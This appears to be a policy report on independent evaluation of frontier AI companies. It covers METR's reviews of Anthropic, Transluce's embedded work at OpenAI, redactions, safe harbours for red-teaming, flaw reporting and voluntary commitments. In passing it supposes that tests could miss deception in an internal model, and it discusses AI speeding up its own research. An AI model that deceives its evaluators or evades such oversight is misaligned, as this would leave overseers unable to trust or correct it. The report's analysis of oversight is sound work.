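Advance review can be harmless. When a reader asked what had been redacted from METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato replied that METR had removed details of OpenAI's assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. None of these cuts changed the evaluation's conclusions or tone. Sato thought this kind of review was reasonable for a public document that was not meant to be robust formal oversight. That defence is harder to use now that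 Anthropic's chief executive has proposed embedded evaluators as a way to verify an industry slowdown.

METR has also found a good way to show what a developer's comments changed. In May 2026 it published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, one written before Anthropic's planned corrections and one after, with an appendix on the differences. METR recommended the first. In that version, it criticised Anthropic for counting a missing survey answer as a "no" and called the report's evidence inadequate. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a whole field of research supported that conclusion. Publishing both versions let readers see the criticism and the company's response, which a single polished text would have hidden.

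### The right to describe a gap

If a report doesn't mention a subject, readers may assume that the evaluator looked and found nothing. Anthropic and METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Because METR disclosed this, readers should not mistake the lack of a conclusion for a clean result.

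An evaluator who relies on interviews with staff may want an attestation, a formal confirmation from the company that the answers are accurate. If the company can decline in private, readers will not know that a key claim rests on one employee's memory. Apollo Research is allowed to say publicly when OpenAI refuses an attestation, so a refusal at least has some consequence for OpenAI.

This right has limits. METR acknowledged that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. And a reader who learns that an important measurement is missing still doesn't know which conclusion it supported.

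Transluce faces a more serious restriction. It will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may publish results only on released models. Apollo's main argument for embedding evaluators was that dangers can arise while a company is using a model internally, so Transluce can't publish the results that best justify embedding. Suppose Transluce found that OpenAI's tests caught deception in every released model but missed it in the internal one. Its public report could include only the reassuring results on released models, perhaps with a note that OpenAI's restrictions had affected the conclusions.

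The board committee will receive the unredacted findings, so someone with authority over the company will know about them. That makes the arrangement much better than a simple ban on publication. But the committee can also decide in private to do nothing, and the public cannot tell whether it made the right decision.

### Silent exit

Any company in the spring pilot could leave for any reason until it had approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not announce the departure. These terms make sense because a company is more willing to try something new if it can back out without publicity.

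If companies can withdraw before a report is published, those with the worst results have the most reason to do so. If six companies join and the two with the weakest safeguards withdraw after reading private drafts about themselves, the public report will cover only four. It will make the industry look safer than the evaluator knows it to be, even if every sentence in it is true. The evaluator could correct for this by publishing the number of companies that started, without naming those that left, but there are so few leading developers that readers would soon guess which ones they were.

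METR said that its work depends on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this influenced both the exit option and smaller decisions along the way. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Some interesting supporting details were also removed without a note, because METR did not think them important enough to flag. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out claims one can't defend is ordinary good practice. But holding unflattering claims to a higher standard will bias a report in the company's favour, even if every individual decision is sensible.

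Evaluators' own rules also limit what they say. Under a confidentiality policy that METR described in February 2026, staff should not comment on developers on the basis of non-public information, and should avoid sweeping comparisons between them except in official communications. Even confirming that METR does not have access to something counts as a possible slip, since a listener could work out the rest by elimination. Developers would probably not share secrets with evaluators who talked freely about them, but the policy also means that a journalist who asks METR which companies have refused it access is unlikely to get an answer.

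### Payment, staff and future jobs

In financial auditing, the client's fee is the obvious threat to independence. The 2026 evaluators have mostly removed that threat. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and Transluce and its staff are taking none from OpenAI, although OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and desks. METR is funded by donations, and its *Updates* page reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to lose a client.

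Losing access would be harder for METR to withstand. Bot Mutiny reports METR's own warning that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Donors could not replace access to Anthropic, because only Anthropic can grant it. AI companies also let METR use their models for free, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Anthropic did so for the autumn study, in which METR used the models mostly to analyse data. This free use benefits METR, but it is a small concern compared with access.

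OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who works on site, and may screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These grounds are reasonable, but they are broad enough that OpenAI could use them to exclude a known critic. Transluce should therefore say if OpenAI turns anyone down, as it has promised to do for requests about data.

Evaluators and developers also hire from the same small group of specialists. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. A cooling-off period would go further by barring evaluators from joining a company for some time after assessing it. Transluce's published terms don't mention one. Such a rule would reduce the temptation to please a future employer and slow the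 movement of secrets between companies. But it would also make evaluation a less attractive job for people whom every AI company wants to hire, and that drawback may outweigh the benefits while there are so few of them.

### Would the missing evidence help rivals?

Anthropic said its redactions to METR's study were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR reported this reason without endorsing it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, defended the redactions on X. According to Brinsa, he conceded that outsiders would find it harder to verify METR's work, but said the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up.

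There are two arguments for withholding information that could help a rival. One is that if the rival speeds up, everyone has less time to make AI safe, which is a public harm. The other is that Anthropic loses business if the rival catches up, which is mostly a private harm. Both arguments apply to a new training technique, but they don't both apply to much other information. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's list of the evidence Anthropic removed includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods instead of more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

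The case for secrecy is strongest for the bottlenecks. A rival who knew exactly what was holding up Anthropic's researchers, and what no longer was, would know where to assign its own researchers. The case is weaker for an estimate of algorithmic progress, which could encourage a rival to spend more on research by showing that large gains are available but would not explain how to get them. It is weaker still for forecasts, which would help a rival plan its next release but would be little help in building it. Forecasts also help show how long governments have to prepare. The case for keeping an intermediate measure secret would depend on what it measured.

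The evidence mostly suggests that Anthropic was not hiding bad news. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, including that Anthropic was probably improving its models twice as fast as before and might already have crossed its own warning threshold. A company trying to avoid embarrassment would have redacted those conclusions first. This makes the stated reason for the redactions more believable in general, but some may still have been unnecessary, and a rounded figure or a six-month delay might have been enough.

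An outside organisation could check whether redactions are justified. In October 2025 METR read both the full and the redacted drafts of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and found the redactions justified on balance. For the February 2026 report, METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave out the non-public evidence, according to its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In the autumn study the redactions were to METR's own text, so a different organisation would need to compare the versions. A government institute with the right security could do this in days.

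In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give legislators the evidence without revealing it to rivals, if Congress kept it confidential.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

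Anthropic's August risk report is the clearest example of what a private version can reveal. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, a claim that Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated on August 14. In the private version, Anthropic gave a best estimate of just under a factor of 2 for the speedup but added, as Brinsa quotes it, that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

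The two versions don't strictly contradict each other, because a company whose best estimate is below 2 can defend "not yet" as a statement of that estimate. But the public version left out the uncertainty. Suppose the central estimate was 1.97, the figure METR derived from one of Anthropic's indicators, and Anthropic was 90% confident that the truth lay between 1.5 and 2.6, a range invented for this example. On a bell curve with a logarithmic scale, used because the figures are ratios, the chance that AI had at least doubled the speed of research would be about 46%. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Lowering it to 1.85 with the same spread still leaves a chance of about 32%, whereas a reader of "not yet" would have put it close to zero.

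The wording matters because a small difference can decide whether Anthropic's safety threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the company's safety policy. Anthropic therefore set the threshold, measured itself against it and chose how to describe the result to the public. It may have done all three honestly, but an outsider with only the public version could not tell how much depended on the wording.

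METR's suggested wording, "roughly two", would have fixed most of the problem with no downside. Even the exact figure would not have helped rivals, since no competitor can train a better model by learning that the figure is 1.97 rather than, say, 1.7. Anthropic evidently agreed by November, when it let METR publish the figure and describe the private text. By then, nearly twelve weeks had passed since the press reported the public version. During those weeks, according to Brinsa, Amodei had named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern.

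METR said only that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by mid-July, and did not accuse the company of deceiving anyone. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the study as the work of colleagues, went further, writing in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already. Members of METR's team also disagreed among themselves about the speed-up. Readers who see only an organisation's agreed wording miss such disagreement, which is often a better guide to the uncertainty than a confidence interval.

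The redaction terms were unrelated to the original problem, because they govern what an evaluator writes and the problem was in a developer's summary of its own evidence. METR could correct that summary only because Anthropic had given METR the private version and then allowed it to publish the comparison.

### The Forum's five conditions

On September 18, 2026, days after Amodei, Altman and other executives had called for embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside evaluations, published an open letter titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. It has more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Staff of Transluce, METR, SecureBio and AVERI also signed in a personal capacity. They have an interest in the outcome because their employers would work under these terms, but they also know best where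 the existing terms cause problems.

The letter makes five requests. Evaluators should be independent, with full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings. Companies should give access to several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and to speak to the board without anyone filtering what they say. Companies should not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, whether by suing or by cutting off funds. Evaluators should get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

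None of the engagements below meets all five, judged by their published terms.

| Condition | METR's spring pilot | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Mostly met, though the need for goodwill affected some decisions | Mostly met, with one staff conflict disclosed | Mostly met, with OpenAI approving staff |
| Several evaluators | Not met, one evaluator | Not met in this study, one evaluator | Partly met, one of four organisations at OpenAI |
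| Transparency | Partly met, silent exit allowed | Partly met, most key evidence removed but the gaps described | Partly met, full findings to a board committee but none on internal-only models to the public |
| Protection from retaliation | No published guarantee | No published guarantee | A route for complaints, no published guarantee |
| Access like a senior employee's | Not met | Not met, Anthropic could decline requests | Not met, by Transluce's own account |

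The third condition would have changed the Anthropic study most. It permits redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The list of grounds might have prevented few redactions, since Anthropic could probably have justified most of them as protecting intellectual property. The time limit would have mattered more, because research secrets go out of date quickly, especially at a company that is improving its models at twice the old rate. An expiry date would let outsiders check METR's judgment while people still cared about the answer.

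Retaliation is the hardest of the five to address in a contract. A company can retaliate by never inviting an evaluator back. This is harder to see than a lawsuit, and a contract could not easily forbid it. METR seems to have this form of retaliation in mind when it mentions future access.

The letter cites an existing standard, AEF-1, as an example of how to make such conditions routine. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, covering access, independence and transparency. Transluce will use it to document the terms of its work at OpenAI. The Forum counts SecureBio, an earlier Transluce evaluation and METR's spring pilot among the early adopters. The minimum can be low. METR's pilot let companies leave silently and remove any non-public information about themselves, so readers still need to check the terms when a report mentions AEF-1.

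### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators can also learn things from employees who talk to them without permission. On October 1, 2026, the press reported that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers from its safety team. Sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI said they had violated company protocols for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

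These are accusations, and whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the researchers shared and why. Sending a training method to a friend is a leak, but a researcher who warns that a company has misled its evaluators might deserve thanks, even if the warning breaks the same protocol.

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in enforcing its rules. Developers open their records to evaluators on the understanding that both sides know what information has left the company, and an employee who bypasses that process makes the next agreement harder to get. But if every fact must pass through an approved channel, the company also decides which facts the evaluator hears. The Forum had asked two weeks earlier for candid, one-on-one conversations between evaluators and staff. Employees who have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs may not speak candidly, even in an interview that OpenAI has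 approved. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved. OpenAI could reduce the damage by telling its staff in writing what they may discuss with embedded evaluators without asking first.

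## What can researchers do without the developer's agreement?

Most people who study AI models have signed no research agreement with the companies that make them. No developer reads their drafts or removes their evidence, so they are freer to publish than METR or Transluce. But a developer can close their accounts or change the models they are studying, and its terms of use often forbid the experiments they want to run.

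### Public products and downloaded models

Anyone can question a chatbot through its website. For larger experiments, researchers pay to use the developer's API, an interface that lets their software send thousands of requests. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments still rely on public products and public information.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites studies of released systems in which outside researchers found leaks of private data, weaker safeguards in less widely spoken languages, and many ways the developers had missed of getting harmful answers.

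Researchers can download an open-weight model without risking an account ban, which Longpre and colleagues give as one reason so much early testing concentrated on Meta's Llama 2. But researchers would rather test the systems that millions of people use, and most of those are closed, so they often have to choose between a model they can examine properly and the one that matters most to the public.

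### Free credits

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each give some researchers free use of their models or computers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) recorded Google's terms below in December 2025. The other terms come from the companies' own pages, including OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* and *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, and Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*.

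| Programme | Who can apply | What they get | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Researchers at universities, research organisations and non-profits in supported countries | Up to $1,000 in API credits for public models | Credits expire after a year, usage policies still apply |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Faculty and postdocs in seven scientific fields who have published in the past three years | Free use of ChatGPT's advanced features | Applications open in rounds, approval not guaranteed |
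| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Researchers working on AI safety and alignment | Free API credits | No unreleased or experimental models, new application for each project |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Researchers on scientific topics that Anthropic considers a priority | Up to $50,000 in API credits per project | No unreleased models, no exemption from the usage policy |
| Google Cloud research credits and Gemma academic programme | Applicants in a competition | Credits | Credits expire each cycle |

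The largest sums are for people who use AI to do science. ChatGPT for Academic Researchers is part of a $250 million initiative and should eventually reach 100,000 people, starting with 10,000, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). The program covers seven fields, all in science, engineering and mathematics, so a computer scientist who tests models could qualify, but a lawyer or sociologist who studies the harm models cause could not.

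OpenAI's smaller programme is the one meant for safety research, including work on misuse and resistance to hostile inputs. OpenAI reviews applications four times a year, and accepted applicants typically wait another four to six weeks for their credits, so someone who just misses a review could wait more than four months. Adan and colleagues found no public rules on what researchers in any of the commercial programmes may publish, although OpenAI's application page refers applicants to a sharing and publication policy.

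Fellowships pay for a researcher's time but rarely provide deeper access. Anthropic's fellows get four months of funding and mentorship and work mainly with open models and public APIs. More than 80% of its earlier fellows produced papers, so researchers can do a good deal with ordinary access. OpenAI's safety fellows get a stipend and credits but only restricted access to internal systems, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Funds New AI Safety Program & Talent Pipeline*.

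### Costs and disappearing models

A thousand dollars pays for many short questions but not for a search for rare behaviour. Looking for an answer that a model gives once in 100,000 attempts takes about 300,000 attempts. If each attempt used 500 tokens, the search would cost $1,500 at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. Tests of agents that work for hours can use far more tokens per attempt.

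A researcher who can pay for an experiment may still be unable to repeat it, because developers update and retire their models. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) asked companies for clear version labels and stable models. Without them, a second team that gets a different result can't tell whether the first team made a mistake or the model changed.

Governments can also interrupt access. In June 2026 the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic disabled both models. Ma (2026) reported in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* that outside research had led to the restrictions, and a cybersecurity chief executive said the research was for defence. Anyone studying either model at the time would have had to stop.

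### Terms of use and account bans

Researchers have to ask a model for dangerous answers to find out whether it will give them. In 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of this work. The rules are meant to deter criminals, but they apply equally to researchers. Longpre and Appel (2025) point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that companies could also apply broad bans on "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection to ordinary research.

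The best-documented bans involve Midjourney, which makes an image generator. The artist Reid Southen showed that the generator could produce images very close to copyrighted ones, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended his accounts without warning or explanation. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and the company blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts. Midjourney warned users in its terms that if their copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Southen co-wrote the safe harbour paper, which describes his case.

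Longpre and colleagues also know of suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection during public interest research, but withhold most details to protect the people involved. In September 2024 OpenAI sent warning emails to users who had asked its o1 model about its hidden reasoning. One recipient, who ran an AI bug bounty programme at Mozilla, complained that the warning hindered safety testing.

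These cases show that bans happen, but not how often. Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Their account of researchers' fears comes from informal conversations with people who had chosen to do this work, so it leaves out anyone the rules had already deterred. The people they spoke to said they avoided the most sensitive subjects and shared findings only with close contacts.

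Automated enforcement makes the problem worse. On its page about credits for scientists, Anthropic says it acts when an organisation's prompts reach a certain rate of violations. A safety researcher may deliberately break the usage policy with almost every prompt, and so have a higher violation rate than a criminal who hides one serious request among a hundred innocent ones.

### What American law allows

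One of the two American laws that worry researchers most is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows lawsuits and prosecutions against people who use a computer without authorisation or exceed the authorisation they have. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling that someone who may use a computer system does not break it merely by using the system for a forbidden purpose. A researcher who breaches a chatbot's terms is therefore probably not breaking this law, but can't be certain, because the court did not settle whether limits written only in a contract can make access unauthorised.

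The Justice Department added some protection in 2022, when it told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing. It also defines such research as looking for security flaws, which may not cover a study of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI.

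The other law is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Security researchers have an exemption. Supporters of AI research asked for another to cover studies of bias and similar faults, but the Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024. The Copyright Office had advised that the obstacles researchers described, such as account bans, came mostly from the companies' control of their own services rather than from Section 1201. The next regular review of exemptions is due in 2027.

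Longpre and colleagues take their examples of legal threats mainly from computer security and social media. Their closest AI example is from the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit, in which OpenAI argued that the newspaper had in effect hacked ChatGPT to gather its evidence. A lawsuit is a remote danger for most researchers, who are much more likely to lose an account. The terms of use let the developer close the account even if neither law applies.

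### The 2024 safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues therefore proposed two promises, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024.

Under the **legal safe harbour**, the developer promises not to "threaten or bring any legal action" over good-faith research that follows its published rules. It treats the research as authorised under the computer misuse law, makes no claim under Section 1201 and waives any terms of use that would forbid the work. If someone else sues, the developer will make it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

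Under the **technical safe harbour**, the developer makes "all reasonable efforts to not penalize user accounts" used for such research. It offers independent review of research proposals and a transparent way to appeal suspensions, and it reinstates researchers it has wrongly penalised. It also agrees not to limit research merely because the results may be bad for the company.

In return, researchers report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They must not harm users or disrupt the service. If they come across other people's data, they stop, report it and delete their copies.

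Longpre and colleagues' most important condition is that the developer must not be the sole judge of good faith. Otherwise, a company embarrassed by a paper could decide afterwards that its author acted in bad faith, so its promise would give researchers little protection. Even a well-written promise has limits, because a company can give up its own right to sue but can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. Some images are illegal to generate for any reason, so Longpre and colleagues want governments to provide guidance and protection for research involving them.

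### Which developers have adopted it

No major developer appears to have adopted both parts in full. When Stanford HAI published a summary of the research in February 2025, none of the seven companies it covered offered comprehensive protection, though several had taken partial steps.

| Developer | Step taken | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Extended its legal safe harbour in early 2024, after seeing a draft of the proposal, to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" | A clear statement of which safety research it covers |
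| Anthropic | Began paying in August 2024 for "novel, universal jailbreak attacks" in areas such as biological weapons and hacking | Protection for most other safety research |
| Cohere | Allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" if researchers disclose flaws properly | An explicit legal promise |
| Google and Meta | Protected traditional security research | Protection for safety research |

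Anthropic later offered early access to the safeguards under test and up to $25,000 for a verified flaw (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). But in its policy for outside security researchers, Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether someone is acting in good faith. Although it generally presumes good faith, it still keeps the discretion that the 2024 proposal asked companies to give up.

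On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) published its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a ready-made set of legal protections that companies can adopt. Companies that do so promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers. They also promise to grant researchers limited exemptions from their terms and to support them if third parties sue. HackerOne did not name any AI developer that had adopted it. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but customers choose whether to add the safe harbour.

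The technical part has made less progress. OpenAI tells researchers who think it banned them by mistake to appeal through its help centre, as any other customer would, which is much weaker than a promise to reinstate them.

### Bad actors who pose as researchers

Developers object that someone planning an attack can also claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling attackers from researchers is the main difficulty with a technical safe harbour.

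A criminal would gain almost nothing from a developer's legal promise not to sue researchers. The promise depends on what people did, so anyone who kept a dangerous answer instead of reporting it would lose the protection. The developer's filters and refusals would also stay in place.

The objection is stronger against the technical part, because an account that stays open gives an impostor more time to try. Reinstating honest researchers afterwards does nothing about an impostor who already has what they wanted. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, perhaps through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American programme that shares computing power and data. Each institution would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse traced to those keys. Meta has already used the University of Michigan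 as an intermediary for research on its social media data. However, a developer might choose only a few friendly institutions. A developer that won't let other bodies help decide whom to approve could at least publish its criteria, answer applications by a deadline and give reasons for its decisions.

Brundage and colleagues add that safe harbours should protect only researchers who follow best practice, and should not create a "liability gap", in which nobody is liable for harm that careless research causes.

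Developers already vet some customers for sensitive work. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* describes programmes in which approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences can get adjusted safeguards. A developer that can check the credentials of a security firm can also check those of a university laboratory, though it would need staff to do it.

### Reporting what researchers find

Safe harbours protect people while they look for flaws, but researchers also need somewhere to report what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by 34 authors from 24 organisations, proposes a reporting system, which Longpre and Appel summarise. Researchers would fill in a standard report giving the system, the time, the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. For harmful outputs, they would also estimate how often the model produces them. Developers would offer legal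 protection and pay bounties for safety flaws as well as security flaws.

The most ambitious part of the proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to every company affected and decide how long to wait before telling the public. A method that exploits a flaw in one model often works on others, so a researcher who tells only one developer may leave its competitors' customers exposed.

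*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing ways to report AI flaws. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven fields to 53. The paper found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels existed.

The FLARE-AI tool produces one report that a researcher can send to several developers, security agencies and public databases. Researchers must fill in six fields. They first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime, so the tool directs anyone reporting that kind of flaw to the proper authorities instead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, and several organisations involved in the project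 have agreed to connect to the tool.

FLARE-AI could take over the centre's job of passing reports on, but someone would still have to settle disputes over when to publish. The team has not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. It also does not protect the person who files the report.

### Who can afford to be independent

The formal rules for credits are fairly open, and OpenAI especially encourages applicants with little money. But researchers told Longpre and colleagues they had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI improved their chances, and some applicants never got a reply.

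Developers have given their best terms to very few outside researchers. In spring 2026, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, three institutions designed their own studies of how people use Claude. They never saw raw conversations, but they were free to publish inconvenient findings. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy.

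Adan and colleagues judge such arrangements by asking who decides what to test, who controls the computers and models, on what terms others can use them, whether those resources are good enough, and whether the evaluator could publish and continue without anyone's permission. They applied these questions to 12 evaluation projects about Africa. In three, African researchers designed tests of AI models but relied on outside computing or model access, and none of the three was more than partly independent. One of these, IrokoBench, which tests models in 17 African languages, depended on five separate short-term grants and credits.

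Of the 12 projects Adan and colleagues studied, only two earned a high rating for independence. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a foundation grant to train and test its own speech models. A South African team with no dedicated funding adapted existing models using university computers and paid cloud services. Independence can therefore be cheap, but both teams could run their models themselves. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests, so this pattern partly follows from their definition. The 12 projects are also not a representative sample.

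There are barriers besides money. Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests by government AI institutes, in which the leading institutes always ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the 2025 test of AI agents, but Singapore ran them. There is no record of Canada, a rich country, running a model in any of the three tests, though it may have preferred other work.

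This division of labour can affect the results. In the same 2025 test, the automated graders disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's researchers were well placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili, but they did not control the graders.

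## What have developers promised, and what have they delivered?

Researchers who have no agreement with a developer get only what it offers everyone else, so developers' public promises matter to them. Since 2023 the leading companies have promised several times to let outsiders test their models or check their safety work. When the companies made these promises, none carried a penalty for breaking it.

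| Promise | Who made it | Words about outsiders | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies, later 16 | "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" | Who the outsiders are, how long they get and what they may publish |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Explain "how, if at all," outsiders help to assess risks | Whether outsiders must take part |
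| Embedded evaluator pledges, September 2026 | Amodei for Anthropic, Altman for OpenAI | "employee-like access" | Which employee's access, and how evaluators report |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies | "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" | The standard for the audit, the access and who counts as independent |

### The 2023 commitments to the White House

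Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed a year later. The first commitment was to carry out red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. It set no minimum amount of testing, so two consultants working for an afternoon would arguably have been enough.

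The July version covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model then released. A company that trailed OpenAI could therefore sign and have no obligations for its weaker models. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best model.

Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to do so from public documents in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the commitments' own wording, and looked for evidence published by each of the 16 companies by the end of 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

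The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (equivalent to 25 of the 30 items), and Apple lowest, at 13% (four items). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Early signatories also tended to score higher, but they were nearly the same companies, since Inflection was the only one of the original seven outside the Forum. The scores therefore can't be used to separate the effects of signing early, belonging to an industry body and being a large company with a lot to publish.

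Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company with excellent security would also have scored zero if it never discussed that security publicly, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Some signatories hardly develop models, so a promise to protect weights did not suit them.

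Outside red-teaming was only one of the 30 items. A company earned the point by publishing evidence of some outside testing, so the point is weak evidence of how many of its models outsiders tested or how much they saw. It also doesn't show that the promise changed what the company did. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, eleven months before it made the promise to the White House.

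Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, perhaps six months after making such commitments, what they have done about each one and whether they would have done it anyway. Reporting this would have required very little of the signatories.

### Seoul and the safety frameworks

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Their promises about outsiders were much less definite. They said they would consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". They also said they would explain how, if at all, governments, academics and others took part in assessing risks, which a company could do by saying that no outsiders took part.

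The deadline had some effect. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks in February 2025. But Stelling and colleagues found only twelve companies with frameworks at the time of their assessment, so at least four of the original 16 had not published one.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies on how much they commit to on paper, and the median score was 18% across 65 criteria. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field and that their scoring involves judgement. Wang and colleagues instead looked for evidence that companies had acted.

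The field's youth does little to excuse some of the gaps, though. On governance, the median score was 20%, while a company that copied the best practice of its peers would have scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described in any detail an executive responsible for risk, a role that companies can fill without any scientific breakthrough.

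The wording also makes many of these commitments hard to break. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Several measured the danger of their own models against what competitors had already released, so they could all lower their standards together. OpenAI's April 2025 framework provided for independent testing where OpenAI judged that a release warranted it and suitable testers were available, so an evaluator who was never asked to test a model could not easily say that OpenAI had broken its commitment.

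Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened earlier commitments without clear justification. If a company doesn't publish a log of its changes and the reasons for them, it is hard for outsiders to tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

### The September 2026 pledges

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei promised much more. He wrote that each leading company should give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", who would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and asked governments to require the same of them.

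Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The comparison makes the pledge look stronger than it is, because bank supervisors answer to a public authority and a bank can't choose or dismiss them.

Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on the same day, September 12. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, also responded favourably, but that response does not commit SpaceX to anything. Karpf mainly objected to the industry regulating itself at all. He pointed out that the company proposing to set the pace was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public.

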